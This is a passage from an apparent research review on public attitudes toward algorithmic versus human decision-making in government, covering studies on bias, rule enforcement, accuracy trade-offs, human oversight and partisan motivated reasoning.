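However, participants in Study 2 were told that the program had no demographic preferences. The study therefore shows what people choose between an impartial machine and a biased human. A real agency can't expect applicants to believe its software is impartial just because it says so.

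Study 3 was closer to ordinary life because it only hinted at bias. Its 318 participants imagined being retail managers who had applied for a job at a department store. Half imagined that they came from a large, prestigious shop and were well respected in the industry, and the other half that they came from a small, insignificant shop and were looked down on. They then chose whether the store's manager or an AI would interview them and decide whether to hire them. The AI was chosen by 19.3% of the respected managers and 41.4% of those who were looked down on. The latter group also said that impartiality mattered more to their choice, though the difference was small (4.03 against 3.74 on a five-point scale).

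Expecting disrespect roughly doubled the AI's share, but most people who expected it still chose the human. The machine's advantage seems much smaller when people aren't told explicitly that the human is biased and the machine isn't.

The scenario also made people in the low-status group feel that rival candidates were more qualified, which might affect their choice by itself. Feeling underqualified would probably have pushed them towards the human, though. *Consumer Preference for Algorithmic vs. Human Evaluation* (2024), a research poster covering loan and rental applications and a federal tax credit, reports that applicants with stronger cases prefer algorithms more strongly, because they want consistency, while applicants with weaker cases want flexibility. A low-status applicant who chooses the AI is therefore probably worried about prejudice rather than about being underqualified.

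The same logic may apply to party politics. *Ad Machina* hypothesises that people in polarised countries can see AI as less partisan than politicians but will still prefer a politician from their own party to an algorithm. That preference would resemble that of the 63% in Study 2 who chose the human who favoured them.

### Enforcing rules and making them

The best evidence that motives in particular matter comes from *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026). "Moral compliance" here means upholding ethical rules that somebody else has made, such as a ban on forced labour in a company's supply chain. Earlier research had mostly asked people about machines making moral decisions, such as whom a self-driving car should endanger in a crash, and found that people disliked the idea.

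In the first four studies, participants read about a company trying to behave ethically. Either an AI system or a human executive checked that the company followed its rules. The researchers described the task in the same words for both and said that both had received ethics training. The scenarios made clear that breaking the rules could pay, for example because executives' bonuses depended on profit. Participants then rated how likely they were to buy from the company, on a scale from 1 to 7. In Study 3, which was about a bank, the score also included how appropriate they found the arrangement.

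| Study and participants | Company | Average with AI | Average with human | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 259 online panellists | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| 2: 203 Australian students | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 | 0.42 |
| 2: 193 Australian students | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| 3: 299 online panellists | Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 | 0.73 |
| 4: 601 online panellists, no record given | Athletic shoes | 4.85 | 4.53 | 0.21 |
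| 4: the same panellists, bad record given | Athletic shoes | 3.49 | 3.19 | 0.22 |

The gaps are given in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's answers are. A gap of 0.26 is small and 0.73 is fairly large. The AI came out ahead in every row. The Study 1 result is a little fragile because the researchers dropped 41 people who read the introduction too fast, and the difference among the rest only just passed the usual statistical test. Study 2 used a different kind of participant and got a clearer result.

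Study 3 also measured how much people suspected the checker of ulterior motives. On a seven-point scale, suspicion averaged 4.36 for the human and 3.02 for the AI, a larger gap than in people's ratings of the bank. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured belief, linked part of the AI's advantage to the lower suspicion, but such an analysis can't by itself show that the suspicion caused the ratings.

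Study 4 was meant to be a tougher test. The researchers told half of the participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. If the AI's advantage comes from its apparent lack of ulterior motives, giving both checkers the same bad record should have shrunk that advantage. But the advantage barely changed, from 0.32 points without the bad record to 0.30 with it.

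Nyilasy and colleagues explain this result by a deep-seated belief that humans are more self-interested. People still attributed more ulterior motives to the human with a bad record (5.34) than to the AI with one (4.84). That defence is reasonable, but the same result would be expected if the AI's advantage came from something other than motives, such as a reputation for consistency. The prediction failed, and the explanation is weaker after Study 4 than it was after the first three studies.

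In another Study 4 comparison, which is more relevant to government, people suspected the AI with a record of ulterior motives more than they suspected the human with no known record (4.84 against 3.64). They were also less willing to buy from the AI's company (3.49 against 4.53). If people thought machines were incapable of ulterior motives, the AI's record should have made little difference to how they saw it. They may have been thinking of the company behind it. Still, people seem to start by assuming that a machine wants nothing, and to drop that assumption quite readily when they hear something bad.

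Study 5 compared enforcing rules with making them. The 302 American participants read about a clothing company that wanted to treat workers fairly. In one version, the company had already committed to outside standards and needed someone to apply them. In the other, it had no standards and needed someone to define them. Participants then used a slider from 0 (a human called Everett) to 100 (an AI called Evalu8) to show which they thought would produce more ethical outcomes in the role.

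The average was 46.9 for enforcing rules and 34.5 for making them, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. People also mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives in 35% of answers about enforcing rules and 18% of answers about making them. They mentioned the idea that moral questions need a human in 33% and 52%, respectively.

Both averages are below the midpoint of 50. For rule-making, people clearly preferred the human. For enforcement, the average is close enough to 50 to count as an even split, and answers varied widely. People found the machine more acceptable as an enforcer than as a rule-maker, but on average they did not prefer it to a human in either role.

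The AI did better than the human in the first four studies but only matched the human in the fifth. One reason may be that participants in the earlier studies saw only one checker and rated the company, while those in Study 5 compared the two checkers directly. The human was also described differently, since the earlier scenarios ended by reminding people of the executives' incentives, while Study 5 presented the temptation to cheat as the company's. A machine looks better next to someone with a bonus at stake than next to Everett, who may be on a fixed salary, as most civil servants are.

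### Tax, procurement and sentencing

Most government jobs mix enforcing rules with making decisions, so it helps to look inside a few of them.

In a tax office, checking declared wages against employers' records is enforcement. Parliament has set the rule, and taxpayers mainly worry that an inspector will go easy on a friend. Setting the tax rate is a decision about who should pay for what. Choosing which returns to audit falls between the two. Someone has to decide whether the software should pursue the largest sums or the easiest cases, because the law rarely specifies this, even though the task looks mechanical. If the findings on enforcement carry over, people should accept software for matching records more readily than for choosing whom to audit, provided someone explains the difference to them.

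Public procurement, in which governments buy goods and services from private firms, fits the explanation best. An official who can steer a contract has an obvious way to profit, and the rules for handling bids are usually written down in advance. Nyilasy and colleagues note that software can screen bids continuously, apply the same rules to every one and log each decision for auditors, which helps explain why Albania gave its AI "minister" this job. But a person still writes the specification, and if an official describes a bridge that only a cousin's firm can build, the software will correctly reject every other bidder and make the award look more honest than it is.

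Sentencing fits this view worst, because a judge's pay doesn't depend on the length of the sentence, so a machine's lack of self-interest is less of an advantage. The usual complaints about judges are prejudice and inconsistency, which are failures of impartiality. Part of sentencing is still enforcement, such as counting previous convictions under a guideline. But how much a defendant's remorse or childhood should count is the kind of moral question that many participants in Study 5 wanted a human to answer. People might therefore accept a computer that works out the range of sentences the guideline allows and still want a judge to choose within it, though none of these experiments tested that.

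European polling from 2024 is consistent with this ordering, since far more people accepted AI for tax returns than for parole. But the higher stakes of parole could produce the same ordering even if beliefs about motives had no effect.

### Where people expect corruption

If people turn to machines because they suspect officials of self-dealing, support should be higher where self-dealing is more common. Castelo investigated this across cultural contexts in *Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion* (2024). According to Nyilasy and colleagues' summary, Castelo studied decisions about allocating resources and found that people in more corrupt settings lean towards algorithms, which they expect to curb corruption and improve productivity.

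This matters for the explanation because it concerns the abuse of office rather than shoes or job interviews. It also fits Study 2 by Claudy and colleagues, in which a biased official made the machine much more attractive. But the second expectation, about productivity, suggests another possible reason for preferring the machine. Offices where clerks demand bribes also tend to be slow, so a citizen may want the computer because they expect it to process paperwork faster.

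The kind of corruption people have in mind may explain why some who think their government is corrupt would still trust a computer it installs. A clerk who wants cash before stamping a driving licence loses that power when software issues the licence, whoever bought the software. A minister who takes a share of a motorway contract can have the software written to suit their own interests. A citizen who mostly deals with clerks therefore has good reason to welcome the machine, much more than one who worries about ministers does.

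Corruption is also only one reason to distrust a government. People who don't suspect anyone of taking money can still think their government is incompetent or wrong, and a disinterested machine wouldn't solve either problem. That may be why Pickering and colleagues didn't find more support for AI among people with less trust in government.

### Online panels and imaginary jobs

An obvious objection is that most of this evidence comes from people on paid survey websites judging imaginary companies. They had nothing at stake, and many of the scenarios did not involve government.

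The objection that panel members may differ from the wider public is a strong one against the percentages. We can't conclude that 63% of citizens would choose a machine over an official who might be biased. The objection is weaker against comparisons between randomly assigned groups, such as those in Study 2 by Claudy and colleagues. Those comparisons would mislead us about the wider public only if other people reacted to favouritism quite differently from panel members, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

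The lack of real stakes may even have made people look more principled than they are. Choosing the impartial machine in a questionnaire involves no sacrifice and makes a good impression, yet most participants still admitted that they would take the human who was biased in their favour. Favouritism would probably be more tempting with a real job or loan on offer. Claudy and colleagues suggest testing this by letting a company's employees choose who decides on their own promotions and bonuses. *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*, from Neuroscience News, reports that over 60% of participants in an online experiment on redistribution did choose an algorithm over a human, though not out of concern about biased decisions.

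The commercial settings are a bigger problem, because a shopper who dislikes how a shoe company checks its suppliers can buy other shoes, but a taxpayer can't choose another tax office. Participants in the studies by Nyilasy and colleagues also judged a machine that would police companies, and strict enforcement against somebody else is easy to like. In the job scenario from Claudy and colleagues' Study 1, where the machine would judge the participants, three quarters wanted the human. Support for an incorruptible tax computer could depend on whether people picture it examining a multinational's accounts or their own.

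Evidence from people who actually depend on a government office gives the explanation less support. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on AI in welfare decisions whose participants included benefit recipients. In the UK research, which concerned Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, many participants said they would prefer human caseworkers even if AI were equally fast and accurate. Telling them that they might be able to appeal did little to change this. A machine's lack of self-interest would matter little here, because a caseworker has little to gain by refusing a claim and a claimant with a complicated life may be hoping for some flexibility.

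The experiments also leave out the person who sets the machine's instructions. Claudy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine attitudes to the people who calibrate the AI, and that trust in an impartial machine may be inseparable from trust in them. Nyilasy and colleagues similarly suggest that people may change their minds about an AI if they think employees can use it to serve their own interests. A simple experiment could describe the same benefits software to everyone and vary only whether an independent audit office or a minister facing an election wrote its rules. If people trusted the minister's version much less, they would be judging the minister, whereas equal trust in both versions would mean that the machine's own lack of interests matters a lot.

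## The view that people judge machines by results and by who keeps control

On the rival view, people judge a government algorithm much as they would any other equipment. They want to know how often it gets things right, what it costs, whether it suits the job and whether somebody can step in when it goes wrong. Its lack of ambitions hardly affects their support.

This view would explain some poll results that have little to do with self-interest. Most of the Europeans who accepted AI for welfare decisions wanted a human to supervise it, and in the six-country study, a short note on the data behind an algorithm made people noticeably more willing to choose it.

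Caring about results can conflict with caring about control. If a machine does better without its supervisor, someone who cares only about results should be happy to dismiss the supervisor, while someone who cares about control would accept a few more mistakes to keep one.

### A say, a fair process and good results

Political scientists call a decision legitimate when the people subject to it consider it proper and worth supporting. They distinguish three sources. **Input legitimacy** comes from having a say in the decision, **throughput legitimacy** from a fair and open process, and **output legitimacy** from good results. If a town moves a bus route, residents might accept the change because they spoke at the hearing, because the council followed its own rules and published its reasons, or because the new bus gets them to work on time.

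An algorithm could improve the bus service but give residents less say. If people care mainly about results, they should accept that trade-off. In April 2019, two researchers tested a much bigger version of it with 572 people in Germany.

Everyone read a short text about how the European Union divides up its annual budget, with a pie chart of the spending. The researchers randomly varied only the ending. In one version EU politicians decided the budget, in another an AI system decided it alone, and in the third the AI suggested a budget and the politicians passed it. Respondents rated the decision on five-point scales. The table shows the differences from the version with politicians alone.

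| What respondents rated | AI suggests, politicians pass | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say (input) | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| The process was fair and appropriate (throughput) | No clear difference | −0.35 |
| The EU would reach its goals (output) | No clear difference | −0.22 |
| I accept and agree with the decision (output) | No clear difference | −0.35 |

The researchers had expected the AI to score better than politicians on results, because people often think of computers as objective and accurate. It scored worse. All three versions showed the same pie chart, so the lower score was due to who had drawn up the budget.

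That fits poorly with the idea that people judge machines by results, but it fits the idea that they care about control. Once politicians had to pass the AI's budget, the AI did no detectable harm except to people's sense of having a say. That sense had little room to fall, since it averaged only 1.90 out of 5 when politicians decided alone.

Respondents also had good reason to be wary, because the text said the AI would use all available data to deliver optimal results but did not explain what "optimal" meant. The respondents were unpaid volunteers, and nearly 60% had a university-level education, so the averages may not hold for Germans in general.

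### What people give up for accuracy

For more routine decisions, results seem to matter a great deal. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. All participants compared systems for deciding on work visas. Half also compared systems for issuing parking permits by location, which left local officials little discretion. The other half compared systems for issuing permits based on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot of discretion.

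Respondents saw five pairs of systems per task and picked one from each pair. Every system used an algorithm. The table shows how much each change affected a system's chance of being picked, in percentage points:

| Change to the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
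| No right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Government does not keep or share personal data | Not varied | +7 | +8 |
| Private company develops the algorithm, not the Home Office | −5 | Not varied | Not varied |
| No information available on how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials' share of the decision rises from nothing to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

The +18 for accuracy in the visa task is the difference between how often systems with 99% and 80% accuracy would be chosen, averaged over the systems' other features. Respondents had to pick one system from each pair, so the average system won 50 comparisons in 100. The three accuracy levels (80%, 90% and 99%) appeared about equally often. A system with 80% accuracy would win an estimated 41 comparisons in 100, one with 90% about 49, and one with 99% about 59.

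If we assume the features don't affect each other, we can add up the estimates. Suppose a Home Office system is 80% accurate and allows appeals, while a private company's system is 99% accurate and doesn't. The private system gains 18 points for accuracy, loses 5 for being a company's and loses 9 for the missing appeal, which puts it 4 points ahead. On average, people value appeals but would give them up for a large enough gain in accuracy.

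These weights depend on the range the researchers chose. Accuracy could vary by 19 percentage points, and if it had varied only between 97% and 99%, it would probably have looked like a minor concern. The +18 doesn't measure the level of public support, because respondents couldn't reject algorithms altogether.

Human involvement mattered surprisingly little, given how strongly Europeans in the 2024 poll preferred supervised AI. One reason may be that a "share of the decision" is hard to picture. Another may be that the right of appeal already gave applicants some protection. A visa system lost 9 points without that right, more than twice what it gained from the largest human share. People may care more about whether someone can fix a mistake afterwards than about how much of the work an official does.

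Support for involving an official also varied with how people preferred to deal with government. People who preferred to do so in person or by phone chose visa systems with no human share 47% of the time and systems with a 75% human share 54% of the time. Among people who preferred apps, the human share made little difference.

In the parking task that allowed much discretion, respondents slightly preferred a 25% human share to none, but a larger share brought no clear benefit. The preference for 25% passed only a lenient statistical test, and Horvath's team didn't ask people why they chose as they did, so the results don't establish that people feared favouritism once officials had room for it.

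### Four more burglaries in a hundred

The same pattern appears in Germany, with policing. König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, ran two conjoint experiments with more than 3,000 people in total. The first, with about 600, concerned algorithms that predict burglaries. In each of ten rounds, respondents chose between two algorithms or rejected both. The algorithms differed in four ways:

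- **Effectiveness** was the share of actual burglaries the algorithm predicted, which was 5%, 10% or 15%.
- **Transparency** ranged from none, where only the software company understood the algorithm, through police insight into its general workings, to thorough testing by independent experts.
- **Stakeholder involvement** meant that the people concerned had no role in the design, gave their opinions or gave their consent.
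- **Running costs** were 6, 12 or 18 euros per household per year.

The first three features correspond to output, throughput and input legitimacy. Respondents valued all three, but effectiveness had by far the most influence. Each extra percentage point of burglaries predicted added about 0.15 to an algorithm's score in the statistical model. Letting the police see how the algorithm worked raised the score by the same amount as 4.5 extra percentage points, so the average respondent would accept a secret algorithm if it correctly predicted four or five more of every hundred burglaries.

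People also did not much mind what kind of transparency they got. They valued independent testing no more than the police having a general idea of how the software worked, although testing is far more likely to uncover a bias. It also made no difference whether stakeholders gave their consent or only their opinions. People seem to have wanted some reassurance more than control.

The second experiment, with 2,661 people, added an algorithm that predicts skin cancer. It randomly assigned people to see low success rates (5% to 15%) or high ones (85% to 95%) for either task. People would give up about 4 points of effectiveness for transparency in the low range and a little over 6 in the high range.

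People who saw only poor algorithms were no more likely to reject them than people who saw only excellent ones. In the first experiment, telling some respondents that a human expert predicted just 2.1% of burglaries also made no difference. So people do judge by results, but mostly by comparing the options in front of them. A minister may therefore be able to make an algorithm look effective just by presenting it beside a worse one.

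Germans cared a lot about results in policing but gave the AI no credit for them in the EU budget. Everyone agrees that predicting more burglaries is better than predicting fewer, but people disagree about how much to spend on farming, so they can't simply accept a worse process there in exchange for a better result. König and colleagues also expect people to want more accountability at the highest levels of politics, and suspect that people who have been harmed by an algorithm's decision would value transparency more than their respondents did.

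### Acceptable, fair and efficient

The answer also depends on what researchers ask people to judge. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) showed each of 1,213 US adults five proposals for using algorithms in government programs. The proposals varied at random in nine ways, including the policy area, the algorithm's accuracy and the rights of the people affected. Respondents judged how acceptable, fair and efficient each proposal was.

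Accuracy mattered most when people judged efficiency, and the policy area mattered most when they judged fairness and acceptability. People also found an algorithm more acceptable if those affected would receive notice, an explanation and a chance to be heard, and if a human took part in the decision.

This is a useful correction to the British and German results. People who want an accurate system may still find it unacceptable if it doesn't let them argue their case. Forced choices between two algorithms can hide that, because respondents must pick one even if they find both unacceptable.

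### How much of the decision the machine makes

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, varied the human's role in more detail. The two Max Planck researchers recruited 1,598 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and randomly assigned them to one of four arrangements:

- An official decides alone.
- An algorithm assesses every case, and so does the official, who then decides.
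- The official usually relies on the algorithm's assessment and only sometimes checks a case personally, but may overrule it.
- The algorithm decides, and the official can't overrule it.

Each participant read about their arrangement in three settings and rated its fairness from 1 to 7. The decisions were whether police should search everybody in a small area for weapons, which pupils a school should admit, and where refugees should live.

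| Setting | Human alone | Algorithm, human always checks | Algorithm, human sometimes checks | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

All the averages are above the midpoint of 4, so even the algorithm that nobody could overrule seemed fair enough to many people. The largest gap in the bottom row is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation.

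Participants also expected the algorithm with constant human checks to be the most accurate arrangement. A mediation analysis linked much of its advantage in fairness over the human alone to that expectation. This supports the idea that people judge by results, or at least by the results they expect.

Accuracy can't explain the low rating for the algorithm alone. Participants thought it about as accurate as the human alone (4.83 against 4.90, a difference small enough to be chance) but still rated it less fair. It lacked an official who could step in. When officials could overrule the algorithm but only sometimes checked its work, the overall fairness rating was about the same as for a human alone. Occasional supervision seems to be enough for many people, though a school applicant might feel differently on learning how rarely officials check.

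The policing results fit this view less well. The human's advantage over the algorithm disappeared, mostly because people thought less of the human. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that publicity about police brutality, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, lowered trust in officers. If so, people's opinions of the official also affect how a machine compares, regardless of its accuracy or who can overrule it.

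### Which human is in control

If people care who keeps control, their views of an AI tool should depend on which officials control it. Between November 2021 and January 2022, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, asked 4,198 Americans to imagine a law enforcement agency considering an AI tool. They randomly varied whether the agency was the local sheriff's office or the FBI, whether the tool would predict crime or look for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. Every version mentioned concerns about errors and privacy.

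People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also somewhat more willing to pay taxes or share personal data for it if the sheriff used it. Outright support barely differed (2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI), and both averages were slightly below neutral.

The preference for the sheriff came mostly from Republicans. They trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less. Most American sheriffs who identify with a party are Republicans, so respondents may have been reacting to politics as much as to distance from Washington.

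Schiff and colleagues found no detectable effect when the agency admitted that it lacked expertise. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the public cares mainly about results, because an agency without expertise will presumably get worse results from the tool. The admission was worded fairly gently, since the agency also hoped to have enough resources in the future, but the sample was large. Whether the tool targeted the public or the police also made no difference on average, though Republicans leaned towards predicting crime and Democrats towards checking on officers.

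### Why these experiments can't rule out motives

None of these experiments directly varied whether a decision-maker had something to gain, or measured whether people thought it did. The conjoint experiments left motives out, so the large weight people gave to accuracy doesn't show that they care little about motives.

Concern about motives may also partly explain people's preferences about appeals, developers and transparency. A right of appeal protects applicants from a spiteful official as well as from a software bug. Horvath's team expected people to dislike private developers partly because profit might conflict with the public interest, and the 5-point penalty for a private company was about as large as the gain from the largest share of human involvement. König and colleagues described transparency to respondents as a way to detect bias, so respondents may have valued it partly because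 they were suspicious of whoever built the system.

A subtler problem is that stating the accuracy gives respondents much less reason to care about anyone's motives. One of the main reasons to worry about a corrupt official is that corruption leads to wrong decisions, and that worry is weaker if respondents already know that 99% of decisions are correct. A real applicant rarely knows the accuracy and may have to guess it from what they know of the people in charge.

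Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that if people care about motives only as a clue to results, then they really care about results. The dispute is therefore over whether motives matter to people in their own right. They might, since plenty of people would resent a judge who took money from both sides and then reached the correct verdict.

Researchers can measure perceived motives. Yurrita (2025) describes 21 interviews followed by an experiment in which 223 people were asked about the ability, benevolence and integrity of the decision-makers in an automated system for enforcing a policy. The experiment varied the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of its data. Only the profile changed how able and benevolent the decision-makers seemed.

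### What the view predicts when results and oversight are equal

Suppose an official and a machine do the same job at the same cost and make the same number of mistakes, with the same supervisor and the same right of appeal. If only results and control matter, people should on average have no preference between the two. Learning that the machine has no interests, or that the official has some, should not change this as long as people believe the rest of the description.

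The evidence on equal performance is mixed. In the study by Mok and colleagues, people rated algorithmic assessments lower than human ones, even though the two were equally accurate and equally biased against particular groups. But *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (2018) reports that people were quite trusting of algorithms that forecast political events and reoffending, even when the researchers told them that humans were just as good. If the prediction were simply correct, neither group should have had a preference.

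*Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers (Extended Abstract)* offers a possible explanation. When humans and algorithms performed equally well, respondents tended to favour humans, but this was due to a subset who expected humans to do better in the real world. Another group preferred algorithms. Both groups wanted much the same things from a decision-maker, whether human or machine.

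That gives the view some support, since it suggests that people share a standard and disagree about who meets it. It also makes the prediction harder to test, because researchers can describe two decision-makers as "equally accurate" in a questionnaire, but respondents may still answer based on their own guess about which one would do better.

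## The view that support for machines is a verdict on the people in charge

On this view, people support a machine when they dislike or fear the human who would otherwise decide. A Democrat, for example, may want an algorithm to set interest rates because they dislike whoever sets them now. If asked why, such people may say the machine is impartial, but they believe this because they already prefer the machine. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people start with the conclusion that suits them and then find reasons for it.

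If the view is right, the same person should want the same machine more under one government than another, and should also think it more impartial.

### When the other side is in charge

Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, report this pattern for AI in policy-making. Liberals accepted AI more, and found it more impartial, when the policy leaned conservative than when it leaned liberal. Conservatives did the reverse. Neither side was consistently more favorable to AI. The researchers think people ask whether AI would disrupt a state of affairs they like or one they dislike. According to ERIM's seminar abstract on the same research, also titled *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, the pattern did not appear for other policy advisers, such as academics and consultants.

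The ratings of impartiality are the hardest result to reconcile with the view that trust in neutral machines drives support. A settled belief that machines are impartial shouldn't change with the political leaning of a policy. However, the published abstract gives only the direction of these effects, with no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the shift could be slight or large.

Cornil and colleagues also suggest their account as one reason earlier studies disagree about whether the left or the right is more averse to algorithms, but it probably isn't the only one. PsyPost's *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds* describes research in which conservatives were more willing to accept AI recommendations based on their own past choices, such as the music they had played. The proposed explanation was a taste for the familiar, which has nothing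 to do with who is in power. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, which includes evidence from Germany, found that people's preferences about regulation led to motivated reasoning only in some cases.

In an experiment in the summer of 2024, *Ad Machina* surveyed about 2,500 Americans on whether they would support AI setting the base interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed the Fed's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link Powell to either party.

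Support for the AI was higher when respondents heard that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. A conference abstract for *Ad Machina* reports a moderate difference of 35% of a standard deviation. Because not everyone takes in what a survey tells them, the preprint estimates the effect of changing someone's perception of Powell's party, and reports that support rose by over 45%.

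This is the best evidence for the view, because Powell, the job and the AI were the same in both versions. But the researchers compared an opponent's appointee with an ally's, so the difference doesn't show whether an opponent's appointee raises support for AI or an ally's lowers it.

Research described in eflab's *Artificial (Partisan) Intelligence?* found that people were less likely to use an AI system if they thought its developers' political affiliations differed from their own. Changes in their beliefs about the system's accuracy did not explain this. The finding supports the idea that people are judging other people, but it counts against the idea that they adjust their beliefs about the machine to fit that judgment, at least their beliefs about accuracy. It also suggests that a voter who wants AI to take a decision away from the other party might change their mind on learning that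 the other party had commissioned the software.

### People with reason to expect bias

Some people have more to fear from an official than a policy they dislike. *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée* ("Representative bureaucracy and attitudes towards automated decision-making"), a summary by the Quebec research group Chaire administration numérique, describes an experiment that Miller and Keiser ran in December 2019. They showed 116 Black and 278 White respondents an invented news story about a dangerous road junction where the local government could either post a police officer or install a red-light camera. Each respondent saw a photograph, chosen at random, of either two Black officers or two White ones.

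Among Black respondents, 43% preferred the camera when the officers were Black and 59% when they were White. On a measure that also covered fairness, the figures were 45% and 69%. The officers' race did not significantly affect White respondents' answers. If the Black respondents were split evenly between the photographs, fewer than 60 saw each one, so the true gaps could be much smaller or larger.

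Miller and Keiser also asked respondents which factors mattered in judging fairness. Of the Black respondents who saw White officers, 36% put the likelihood of being searched among the top two factors, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers. Some of these respondents may have wanted a camera because it can't search anyone and would keep an officer away from their car, whether or not they believed it was neutral.

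People also support traffic cameras for reasons other than policing. Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases* reports on a survey of 1,468 American adults. Cameras were supported by 78% of those who agreed that racial profiling occurs, 83% of those who disapproved of profiling, and 61% of the small group who strongly approved of it. That last group presumably had other reasons, such as road safety.

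#### Choosing a hospital in the pandemic

The largest set of experiments on this question concerns hospitals. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore during 2020. Participants imagined that they were severely short of breath and had to choose between two hospitals that were running low on supplies. A doctor decided which patients got priority at one hospital, and an algorithm decided at the other.

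Before choosing, some participants read about inequality in the pandemic. In Studies 1 and 3, they learned that Black people made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths, and that there was some evidence that White doctors under-diagnosed Black patients. Participants in the first three studies answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor's hospital) to 5 (definitely the algorithm's), and those in the fourth picked one of the two hospitals.

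| Study and participants | Without the text on inequality | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Black Americans | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| 1: White Americans | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| 2: Students in Singapore | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| 3: Black Americans | 2.05 | 2.60 |
| 3: White Americans | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| 4: Black, Latino and Indigenous Americans | 21% chose the algorithm | 33% chose the algorithm |
| 4: White Americans | 17% chose the algorithm | 20% chose the algorithm |

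Reading about inequality increased support for the algorithm in every row, although the changes for White participants in Studies 3 and 4 were small enough to be due to chance. But people rarely came to prefer the algorithm. Black participants in Study 1 were about evenly split between the hospitals after reading, and in Study 4 two thirds of the people with the most reason to worry still chose the doctor.

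The text used in the Singapore study described low-paid foreign workers catching COVID-19 in crowded dormitories. It did not blame doctors, and a hospital algorithm could have done nothing about the problem. Support for the algorithm rose anyway, but only among students who ranked themselves relatively low in society. This looks more like a verdict on the people in charge than a careful comparison of doctors and software. Wu (2025), in *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*, reports a similar result from seven experiments with 961 people, who preferred algorithms more when they attributed inequality to external causes.

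To find the mechanism, Bigman and colleagues asked participants in Study 3 how far people should defer to doctors. Among Black participants, belief in doctors' authority fell from 3.34 to 3.05 on a five-point scale after they read about inequality. A mediation analysis linked this fall to the rise in support for the algorithm, but the fall accounted for only 0.06 of the 0.55 rise. Trust in physicians, measured separately, explained none of it. Lower regard for doctors therefore seems to explain only a small part of the rise in support.

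The later results are also less secure than the earlier ones. Bigman and colleagues excluded participants who could not correctly say whether the text had mentioned inequality. When they included everyone, the overall effects in Studies 1 and 2 were still statistically significant, but those in Studies 3 and 4 were not.

#### Women judged by men

Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, studied women's choice of evaluator in three experiments with 1,107 participants. In the first, unemployed women chose whether an algorithm or a person would assess their chances of finding work, and had a real incentive to choose carefully. They were more likely to pick the algorithm if the person was a man rather than a woman. The other two experiments found the same in hypothetical hiring and career development situations.

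Pethig and Kroenung note that in 2018 Austria's public employment service published the details of an algorithm for the same task, and that it predicted lower chances of finding work for unemployed women than for men with the same characteristics. Someone who chooses an algorithm to avoid a man's prejudice may therefore get a forecast that reflects the prejudice of past employers.

#### When a better human is available

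Fear of one official doesn't always make people choose a machine. For *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao and Wright (2022) ran a conjoint experiment in October 2020 with 970 people in the United States, who imagined they had applied for welfare. Participants chose who would check their eligibility and whether they had filled in the application properly. Each saw three pairs of reviewers, which could be algorithms or officials of different races and genders, with different amounts of training.

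On average, participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose an official than an algorithm. Training had a much larger effect, giving reviewers with five or six years of it a 30-point advantage over those with less than one. Black participants were over 10 points more likely to choose a Black official than an official of another race.

The researchers expected Black participants to prefer AI to officials who were not Black. Instead, the participants showed no clear preference between the two, though they clearly preferred Black officials to AI.

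Women in this experiment did not seem to care whether the official was a man or a woman when the alternative was AI, unlike the women in Pethig and Kroenung's studies. Checking a form probably gives a prejudiced man less room to do harm than judging someone's career prospects does. The low stakes may also help explain why Black participants reacted less strongly here than in the experiment on policing.

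### Discontent with politics in general

A broader version of this view is that citizens who have given up on politicians will welcome machines in their place. IE University's 2021 poll seemed to support it, but the proposal in the poll's question also included a smaller parliament. König tested the idea more carefully with 1,115 Germans from an online panel representative of people aged 18 to 74.

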